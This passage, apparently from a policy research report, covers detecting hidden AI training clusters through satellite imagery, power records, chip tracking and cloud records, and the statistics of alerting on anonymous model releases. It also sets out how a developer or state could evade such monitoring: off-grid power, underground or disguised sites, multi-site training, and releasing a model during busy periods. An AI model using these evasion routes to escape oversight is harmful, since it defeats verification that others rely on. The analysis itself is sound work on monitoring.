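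A cluster's electricity use also depends on its type of chip. Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site Epoch AI knows of, needs 0.84 kilowatts. A hidden Chinese cluster built from domestic chips might therefore use two and a half times as much electricity as one with the same computing performance built from the newest American chips.

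The model behind Ox Alpha needed about 1,000 H100s for three months, so a satellite search would probably have found nothing. But a model ten months ahead of the public trend would need an estimated 1.7 million H100s, more than even Colossus 2 has (1.475 million H100-equivalents). Physical searches therefore work best for the models that would cause the most alarm, unless the developer stole the weights or discovered much better training methods.

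### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres by the cooling units, backup generators and substation around them. It counts the fans on the cooling units, estimates how much heat the units can remove, and works out how many chips would produce that heat. It thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

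Images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged one building operational partly because moving fans had left coloured marks in a satellite picture. Thermal images from drones can do the same, but neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing.

Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier provides the best published evidence on how small a data centre satellites can find. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the sample had only four small sites, the true detection rate below 10 MW could be as high as 49%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on this analysis alone.

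Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit near there. A 10,000-chip data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use ordinary chillers, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

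Some large sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI often starts with a tip about a site's location, which a covert project would try to keep secret. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

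### Electricity and permits

Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could search its records for customers with a high, flat load. A search with a 10 MW threshold would also return paper mills, smelters, chip factories and large hospitals, and lowering the threshold to 1 MW would add cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets. Cryptocurrency mines have especially similar loads to data centres. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

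Permits often contain more information about a site than its electrical load does. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the site's address, its owner and the capacity of each generator. Many local governments publish these documents, but a national government building a secret facility can withhold its own.

A covert project could also avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. It does seem to defeat monitoring based on utility records, but gas turbines would add exhaust, fuel deliveries and more equipment that a satellite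 could photograph.

Closer measurements help when an operator declares a site but lies about what it does there. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests software that looks for this rhythm, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The software detected training in at least three-quarters of five-minute windows against most of the concealment methods tested. At a three-quarters detection rate, four independent windows would give a 99.6% chance of detecting training at least once. Real windows are not fully independent, because a concealment method that works once may work again, but training runs last for days or months, which gives many more chances to detect them.

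A minority of methods hampered detection, but they also made training slower or less efficient. Some workloads other than training also set off the detector. Detection also requires a meter at the site, so someone has to find the site first.

### Chip sales and smuggling

Chip records can reveal missing hardware even when nobody knows where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a dataset in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

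Records of AI chip production are good because few companies can make the parts. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips are harder to track after the first sale.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity. Public allegations, most of them not yet tested in court, account for nearly 300,000, mostly in two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of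 which Nvidia could locate about 86,000.

Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators have found about 25% of the smuggling. The text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Dividing the alleged total by 25% would give over a million, but Epoch AI discounts weak allegations and chips that may never have reached China, which lowers this half of its estimate to 530,000. For the other half, it multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gets 700,000.

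The agreement between the two halves is encouraging but fairly loose. The 25% figure is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, were of similar size, but the three are not independent, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's count of sellers both draw on the Center's estimate.

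Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis of customs data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the same chips as in the court cases, so the 170,000 shouldn't be added to the 660,000.

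Smuggled chips may be spread across many sites. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. An analyst might well see a single site holding all 660,000 H100-equivalents, since it would need several hundred megawatts, but the same chips divided among a few hundred buyers would be almost invisible from above.

### Rented machines and training at several sites

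A developer can rent chips instead of building a data center that it would have to hide. The smuggling estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers use through cloud services, because American rules generally allow such use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without a measure such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

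A cloud company's records would show who paid, how many chips the customer reserved and how long it used them. Thousands of connected chips running for weeks would suggest training. But the customer could be a front company or split a project among several providers. Whether investigators can get the records depends partly on who operates the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could bring a site under a foreign government's legal authority.

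Training a model across several sites makes physical detection harder. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have as many chips as one 10,000-chip cluster, but each site would draw only 1–2 MW and could use ordinary chillers. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models on chips at more than one campus. Their dataset lists each campus separately, so it would not show that several were used to train the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies the growing success of this kind of training as a challenge for inspections.

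Communication between distant sites slows training. Sending the weights of a 320-billion-parameter model at one byte each over a 10-gigabit line takes more than four minutes. If the sites had to do this after every training step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If they exchanged results every few hours, the delay would be small, although the model might learn less efficiently.

An eavesdropper could also look for these exchanges. In a single cluster, the heaviest traffic stays inside the building, but between sites it has to travel over outside lines. Regular transfers of hundreds of gigabytes might be noticeable there, though they might also look like ordinary backups.

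### Purchases, staff and intelligence

Suppliers of servers, cooling units and generators may notice a project that has kept its chips secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using these suppliers' public statements and private records, since a data centre needs many specialised components. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors pointed out that the company receiving the servers had far too little space to use them, a mismatch that investigators can detect without satellite imagery.

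But suppliers can inspect a customer and still miss a diversion. According to a report that Epoch AI quotes, the size of a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company prompted an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

Hiring is another possible clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from journals. AI researchers who stop publishing and name no new employer might raise similar suspicion. This clue is much weaker today because commercial laboratories already keep a lot of research secret. Two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment.

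Informants are potentially the best source on a small project, since someone who works on it can describe its purpose however small the building is. But fewer people work at a small site, and each would be easier to identify as the source of a leak.

A closed cluster is harder to find through signals intelligence. A training run may need little outside traffic beyond occasional downloads, and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. They may be useful for underground facilities, unless the operator damps the vibrations.

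### How complete public inventories are

Pilz and colleagues collected about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, the Top500 list of fast computers and other public records. They estimated that these represented 10% to 20% of global capacity in March 2025. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. They found only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, although by a separate measure they covered 10% to 20% of China's total computing performance.

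The gaps have ordinary explanations. Companies may keep clusters quiet to confuse competitors, or announce only the biggest. Chinese owners may also keep theirs quiet to avoid American sanctions, and China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022.

Epoch AI's newer inventory uses satellite images and permits as well as announcements. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists the 13 American sites it began with. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because both the sites' capacity and the global total are uncertain.

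Most of the missing capacity surely belongs to ordinary companies, and Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of it. But the missing capacity is large enough that it could easily include an undeclared training cluster too. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million, and the missing 54% would be nearly 12 million.

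Another inventory, by the intelligence company Strider, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 of them operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a SemiAnalysis model that companies can buy but the public can't see. Governments presumably have better inventories.

### Verification proposals

Researchers designed most of these methods for treaties. Wasil and colleagues argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the methods should give early and reliable warning, before a country gains a meaningful advantage by breaking the rules. The release of an anonymous model is a late warning by this standard, because the developer has already finished training it.

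Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed checks on chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and developers would keep records proving how they produced those weights. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If an undeclared run used 10,000 of a country's million registered chips, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The method misses unregistered chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips through the supply chain, starting at the factory.

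*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes combining several layers of evidence, including searches for undeclared sites and checks that declared data centres don't contain hidden rooms.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 comparison found that the eight proposals mostly recommend the same methods for finding hidden chips, without asking how small a cluster each method can find. That question matters because four proposals would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. With H100s at the rate used earlier and a 94-day run, the limits convert to the following:

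| Limit on training compute | Proposals with this limit | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 300 | Under 1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 3,000 | 3–6 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 300,000 | 300–600 MW |

Satellites could probably find a cluster big enough to exceed the highest limit within three months, but they would probably miss one that could exceed only the lower limits. As training methods improve, more of the dangerous cases will move into the lower rows. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years.

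### Disagreement about concealment

The argument that big clusters are hard to hide rests mainly on heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which has to leave the building, and Epoch AI's success at measuring sites from their cooling fans supports this view. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. But they don't think anyone can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, and they describe their knowledge of deliberate concealment as very uncertain.

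*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives more weight to the possibility that a determined state could generate power secretly and build underground. Methods that detect digging may not be able to tell an underground data centre from a tunnel or bunker.

Some of this disagreement comes from assuming that concealment means hiding a building. A state could put the chips in a military base or a factory that already uses a lot of power, or train the model inside a known commercial data centre. That would be much easier than hiding a new 100 MW site, and satellite images would do little to expose the training. For a country under export controls, the chips might be harder to hide than the electricity. Even so, the diversions alleged in the Supermicro case alone would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

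### Interpreting a match or a failed search

A cluster that could have trained a model may have had nothing to do with it. Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents could have pre-trained the model behind Ox Alpha in a day or two, and some Chinese media named Huawei as a supplier of the chips that served it. An investigator could easily infer too much from this about where Z.ai trained the model, because many other clusters were big enough and the model may have been trained on different chips.

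Even when the developer is known, there is often no established link between a training run and a specific cluster. Pilz and colleagues found a plausible cluster for about half of the largest training runs, but official confirmation for only a third. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site, or how much of it that company uses.

Timing can strengthen a match between a cluster and a model, for example if the cluster started running a few months before the model appeared and no other customer's work explains its use. Customer records, an informant or files from the training run would be much better evidence than size and timing together.

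The value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to find a cluster if one existed. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden cluster exists. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 7.7% if the search would detect a real cluster 25% of the time, and to 1.1% if it would detect one 90% of the time. A search for 1,000 chips in an uncooperative country is probably closer to the first case, while a search for an openly built site with several hundred thousand chips may come close to the second.

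Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Satellite images and utility records are mostly independent for an ordinary data centre, but both would miss a project that put its chips in a large factory with its own power station.

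## Base rates, false alarms and alert thresholds

Even an accurate test for capability outliers will raise mostly false alarms if real ones are rare enough. How far to trust an alert depends on three numbers:

- the base rate, meaning the share of anonymous releases that are alarming;
- the test's sensitivity, meaning the share of alarming releases that it flags;
- its false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless releases that it flags.

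In this section, an alarming release means a capability outlier from an undeclared programme, a developer nobody was monitoring, or someone who stole model weights.

### Estimating the base rate

Xi's list of 20 anonymous releases from 2025 and 2026 is the best available starting point. His paper links 13 of them to a maker. These are the ten whose launch settings he checked, plus Ox Alpha, Owl Alpha and Sonoma Sky Alpha (a second codename for xAI's Grok 4 Fast). All 13 came from seven established companies, and none was alarming.

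If the true base rate is b, the probability that N independent releases are all harmless is (1 − b)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of b that makes this probability 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Cases, none of them alarming | 95% upper bound on the base rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound of 14% would apply only if all 20 of Xi's releases had known, harmless makers. For larger samples, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, the risk is at most about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 15% after 20 operations without complications, or after 20 anonymous models that were all harmless.

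Even 13 releases may overstate the evidence, because several came from the same company. A second anonymous test by OpenAI is little evidence of who else might use a codename. Counting the seven companies instead raises the bound to 35%.

The sample is also biased towards harmless releases, because it excludes releases whose maker never came forward. It comes from developer platforms, whereas the leaked model miqu-1-70b appeared on a file host.

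The rate of alarming releases depends on how "alarming" is defined. Union Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha, which appeared after Xi's count, bring the number of releases with a named maker to 15. If any release from an unfamiliar maker counted as alarming, Union Alpha would qualify because its developer is Unbiased, and the rate would be one in 15, or 7%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32%. But Union Alpha showed no sign of being a capability outlier, so the count of alarming releases is still zero.

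#### From an upper bound to a working figure

An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when a calculation combines several bounds. For example, an analyst who combined the worst plausible base rate with the worst plausible rate of missed cases would get a result much more extreme than either 95% bound suggests.

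Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a prior, a stated belief based on whatever else is known, and updating it with the observed cases. They also caution that different priors meant to express no knowledge can give conflicting answers. Two standard priors of that kind, updated with 13 harmless releases, give base rates of 6.7% and 3.6%. Someone who began at 1%, with as much confidence as 100 earlier cases would justify, would end at 0.9%, because 13 cases are too few to change a firm opinion much.

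The examples below assume a base rate of 1%. This may well be too high, since a secret programme has little reason to let outsiders try its model, but nobody has the data to show that the rate is 0.1% instead.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose 1,000 anonymous models appear and ten of them are more capable than any known developer's models. A test with 90% sensitivity flags nine of the ten. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 99 of the other 990. Only nine of the 108 alerts, about 8%, are correct.

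Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

The table shows the result for a sensitivity of 90%:

| Base rate | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten almost exactly offsets a tenfold drop in the base rate. Raising sensitivity helps much less. With a 1% base rate and a 10% false-positive rate, only 9% of alerts would be correct even if the test caught every alarming model.

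Under the same assumptions, a model that triggers no alert has about a 0.1% chance of being alarming, down from 1% before the test. That chance is low mostly because the base rate is low, and even an untested model would be 99% likely to be harmless.

The assumed sensitivity of 90% is probably generous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses the same figure for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling standards. The agency's inspectors can visit declared sites and measure what is there, while someone testing an anonymous model has only its answers and some billing data. The tester also has no confirmed example of an alarming release on which to measure sensitivity.

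A developer who wants to avoid detection will also look for the release route where detection is least likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that the chance of catching a rational cheat is therefore close to the chance on that route. If an alert system caught 95% of alarming models on gateways but 30% of those on file hosts, 30% would be the safer figure to plan with. At a 1% base rate and a 1% false-positive rate, using that figure would lower the share of alerts that are true from 48% to 23%.

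#### Alerts per year

Xi's list averages roughly ten releases a year. At a 1% base rate, an alarming model would appear once every ten years on average, and a test with 90% sensitivity would catch one about every 11 years. With a 10% false-positive rate, the test would also raise about one false alarm a year.

A team that ran this system for five years would expect five false alarms and would have a 64% chance of never seeing a true alert. The team could easily conclude that the system didn't work, even though it was performing as designed. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the team would expect only one false alarm in ten years, so it would have little practice at investigating alerts when a real one arrived.

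The expected number of missed releases is the yearly rate of alarming releases, multiplied by the chance of missing each one and by the number of years. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the expected number missed over ten years is 0.1 at 90% sensitivity and 0.7 at 30%.

#### A million uploads

File hosts receive many more models. Suppose a repository receives a million uploads a year, ten of them alarming, and tests every one with 90% sensitivity:

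| False-positive rate | True alerts a year | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A false-positive rate of 1%, which would be excellent on a gateway, would produce 27 false alarms a day here. No known test of AI models has been shown to have a false-positive rate as low as one in 100,000.

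The repository could get closer by testing in stages. A program could first discard copies of known models, obvious retrained versions of them, and models far too small to be outliers. If this removed 99.9% of the harmless uploads and kept 95% of the alarming ones, about 1,000 harmless and 9.5 alarming models would remain. The base rate among them would be almost 1%, and a second test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would give about nine true alerts and ten false ones. This works only if the second test doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The first stage would also discard a stolen model that somebody had disguised as an ordinary retrained Llama.

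### Intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have long faced this problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined an office with a few dozen computers that produced a million log records a day. He assumed ten records for each event and two attempted break-ins a day, so only two of the 100,000 daily events were intrusions.

Even a detector that caught both of a day's intrusions would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, the share would drop only to 58%. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so about 2% would be true. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

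He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device whose alarms were wrong half the time. Security specialists had known since at least the 1940s that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during working hours, because staff used to false alarms would be less likely to react if it went off. A developer hoping to go unnoticed might similarly release its model in a month when many other models appear under codenames.

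Axelsson distinguished signature detectors, which look for traces of known attacks, from anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual. In the tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than he thought acceptable. Some signature detectors came close to his target, but in one large evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. An alert for undeclared developers has to rely mostly on anomaly detection, because nobody has a confirmed example from which to build a signature.

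He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions, and he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. The comparison also fits a repository better than a gateway, where an analyst who sees ten anonymous models a year can spend weeks on each one. That would be impossible with 100,000 events a day.

### Demonstrating a low false-positive rate

To show with 95% confidence that an alert system's false-positive rate is below 1%, its developer would have to run it on 299 harmless models without a false alarm, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. With one false alarm, the developer would need 473 models.

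Published tests fall far short of this. Xi's token-count rule rejected all six unrelated services in his main set of measurements, which is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 39%. Chen could score only two of the six unrelated pairs in the holdout test. Both were correctly rejected, which by the same formula is compatible with a rate of up to 78%. These tests also check only whether two services look related. A full alert system might make other mistakes, such as overestimating a model's capability.

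Waiting for the 299 anonymous releases needed would take about 30 years at ten a year. A quicker way is to hide the names of known models and test those instead. OpenRouter's catalogue alone had 422 models in August 2026. But many of them are close relatives, so 299 models from a few dozen companies provide less evidence than 299 independent ones. The developer would also have to set every threshold before the test, because a method can do much worse on new models than on those used to set its threshold, as Chen's did.

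Any published rate should also be accompanied by how often the system fails to produce a result, as happened with half of Chen's holdout pairs. At that failure rate, if an alert system recorded every failed measurement as "matches no known developer", half of all harmless models might look suspicious only because of a request limit. If it ignored failed measurements, a sensitivity of 90% on the measurable models would mean only 45% overall.

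### Combining signals

No single signal is likely to be good enough, so an investigator will want to combine several. The easiest way is to convert probabilities to odds. A 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99. Each signal has a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(signal | alarming) / P(signal | harmless)

The investigator updates the odds by multiplying them by this ratio. A test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 9 when it raises an alert. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, which is the same 8% probability as before. If a second, independent signal has the same ratio, the odds rise to 81 to 99, or 45%. A third such signal raises them to 729 to 99, or 88%.

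Some evidence has a ratio below 1 and lowers the odds. Suppose an anonymous service returns Z.ai's error codes, and 20% of harmless models would do this but only 2% of alarming ones. The ratio is 0.1, which would bring the 8% probability back down to 0.9%.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among harmless models and also among alarming ones. Signals from the same serving stack usually are not independent. For example, two token-count tests might each wrongly report "no match" for 10% of harmless models. If the tests were independent, both would be wrong for 1% of harmless models. But if 8% of harmless models run on services that vary their hidden prompts in a way that always breaks both tests, both would be wrong for about 8%.

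If both tests report "no match" for 81% of alarming models, treating the tests as independent would give a likelihood ratio of 81. The real ratio is about 10, barely more than one test provides. With a 1% base rate, two "no match" results therefore imply a 9% chance that the model is alarming, rather than the 45% implied by a ratio of 81.

For the same reason, Xi uses how often the whole set of texts has produced a false match, rather than multiplying the chances that two tokenizers agree by coincidence on each text. An investigator could similarly use one likelihood ratio for all the measurements of the serving stack.

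Signals from different sources can also share a cause. If a known company releases a model with a new architecture, its tokenizer may not match any known one, its style may be unfamiliar and estimates of its size may be wrong. Three investigators using different methods could then all report something strange about an ordinary product.

### Nuclear-test monitoring

Monitoring for nuclear explosions is a useful comparison because its operators have decades of experience with very rare events. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events from 2000 to 2024 in the reviewed bulletin of the organization's International Data Centre, which collects the stations' data. Nearly all were earthquakes or other non-nuclear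 events. North Korea's six nuclear tests were the only known ones in that period, so the base rate was about one in 136,000.

According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, the centre has reviewed between 34,000 and 39,000 events in a typical year since 2009. After analysts have reviewed them, a program sorts them by features that distinguish earthquakes from explosions. One is depth, since nobody can set off a bomb as far down as many earthquakes occur. Another compares the strength of waves that travel along the surface with waves that travel through the Earth. The results are roughly:

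| Category | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Not considered because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Not enough data | 19% |
| Considered but not screened out | 14% |

The last category contains about 5,000 events a year. With one known test every four years, only about one in 20,000 of them is a nuclear explosion. This is a very poor detector by Axelsson's standard, but it is still useful because keeping an event on the list doesn't accuse anyone. The program removes clearly harmless events and leaves the rest for governments to examine with better evidence.

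The centre leaves many harmless events on its list to avoid removing a real explosion. It still calculates a score based on regional seismic waves, but stopped using it for screening because it increased the risk of removing an explosion. The centre also treats "not enough data" and "not screened out" as separate categories. Among events with magnitudes between 3.5 and 4, 38% lack enough data, compared with about 2% of the largest events. A small anonymous model with few users would probably be hard to measure for similar reasons.

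The centre's attempts to detect bombs by combining signals, such as a suspicious tremor and radioactive gas nearby, are less encouraging. *Analysis of Data Fusion between Waveform Events and Radionuclide Detections* (Fernández-Godino, Lucas and Myers, 2022) examined how often the centre's software found such pairs in 2021. The software could link 20,924 of 38,037 tremors and other events (55%) to at least one detection of radioactive material. There was no known nuclear test that year, so every link was almost certainly false.

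If 55% of harmless events have a link, the likelihood ratio of a link is at most 1/0.55, or about 1.8, even if every real explosion had one. The software links so many events because it looks back over 14 days and wind can carry radioactive material a long way. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release similar material all the time. A station at Takasaki in Japan had by far the most links, because it is in an earthquake zone and downwind of many such sources.

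Finding a data centre big enough to have trained an anonymous model is similarly weak evidence, because nearly every harmless model would match one too. Fernández-Godino and colleagues recommend better screening before or during the matching. They also mention more specific evidence, such as isotope ratios that a reactor could not have produced. The equivalent for a model would be a training log or a customer record.

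Test-ban monitoring has a large advantage over any alert for AI models because countries carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests in the twentieth century. Seismologists therefore know what explosions look like and can measure how often their methods miss one.

### Costs and thresholds

How probable an alarming release must be before an alert is worthwhile depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a model is alarming after all the tests, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alert is cheaper if

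p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 5% if a miss is 19 times as harmful, and to 1% if it is 99 times as harmful.

M should include only the harm that an alert could prevent. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* illustrates this with a disease. Missing the disease causes 95 units of harm, treating a healthy person causes 5, and a patient who is diagnosed and treated still suffers 15. Detection and treatment therefore prevent 80 units of harm, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%, instead of the 5% that results from using all 95. If nobody could do anything about a detected model, M would be zero and no alert would be worthwhile.

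The rule can also set the bar for a capability test. The bar suggested earlier was 13 points above the public trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), nine for known companies' unreleased models and four for measurement error. Consider a harmless model with a true lead of nine points and an alarming one with a true lead of 15:

| Bar | Harmless model exceeds it | Alarming model exceeds it | Likelihood ratio |
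|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 16% | 97.5% | 6 |
| 13 points | 2.5% | 84% | 33 |

In 1,000 releases with a 1% base rate, lowering the alert threshold from 13 to 11 points would catch 1.4 more alarming models and add up to 138 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In practice, either threshold would produce far fewer false alarms, because most harmless anonymous models are far less than nine points ahead.

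### Graded alerts

One could reply to Axelsson that low precision matters little when alerts take little time to check. At ten releases a year, alerts that are right 8% of the time waste a few days of an analyst's work each year. If those days cost a thousandth of what an early warning could save, the cost rule justifies spending them whenever the probability that an alert is right exceeds 0.1%.

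The same 8% would not justify publicly accusing a government. A false accusation could damage relations between states. It might do as much harm as a missed programme, which would put the threshold near 50%. A sensible system would therefore have several grades of alert, each with its own threshold and response. A low-grade alert might lead only to more tests, and a higher one to confidential questions for the companies that could have made the model.

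The reply is convincing for gateways, and the test-ban centre has shown that a list of mostly harmless events can be useful for decades. It is weaker for a repository with 10,000 false alarms a year, where even an hour on each would take about five full-time analysts. People may also ignore the grades. A journalist who learns that a government has flagged a Chinese model may not mention that nine in ten such flags are false, in which case an alert meant to have minor consequences does as much harm as a public accusation.

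The probabilities attached to alerts are also hard to check. If a system gives its alerts an 8% probability and raises one a year, nobody could tell within a decade whether the true figure was 8% or 1%. Analysts would do better to practise on questions that are answered quickly. For every anonymous release, they could predict the maker and publish a hash of the prediction, as Xi now advises, and see within weeks how often they were right. A cooperating laboratory could also put an unreleased model on a gateway without telling the analysts, which would be a rare chance to test the system's sensitivity.

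### Waiting for a claim

One of the easiest tests is to wait for someone to claim the model. Where the release and claim dates are both known, companies have usually claimed their anonymous models within about a week, while an undeclared programme would probably never do so. If two-thirds of harmless models have a named maker within two weeks and no alarming model does, two weeks without a named maker has a likelihood ratio of 3. If an earlier test had left an 8% probability that a model was alarming, that probability would rise to 21%.

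As a model stays unclaimed for longer, further silence adds less evidence, because some harmless models are never claimed. Xi's paper names a maker for 13 of the 20 releases it covers. If the other seven were harmless and never claimed, even permanent silence would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.9 and would raise a 1% probability to 2.8%. If only 10% of harmless models were never claimed, permanent silence could raise it to 9%. Big Pickle's nine months without a known maker are therefore little cause for alarm, especially as nobody has shown that it is unusually capable.

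A developer's silence is probably stronger evidence when the unclaimed model is very strong, because a company would want the credit for it. The explanation may still be innocent, since a laboratory might test a powerful model anonymously and later shelve it for safety reasons, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

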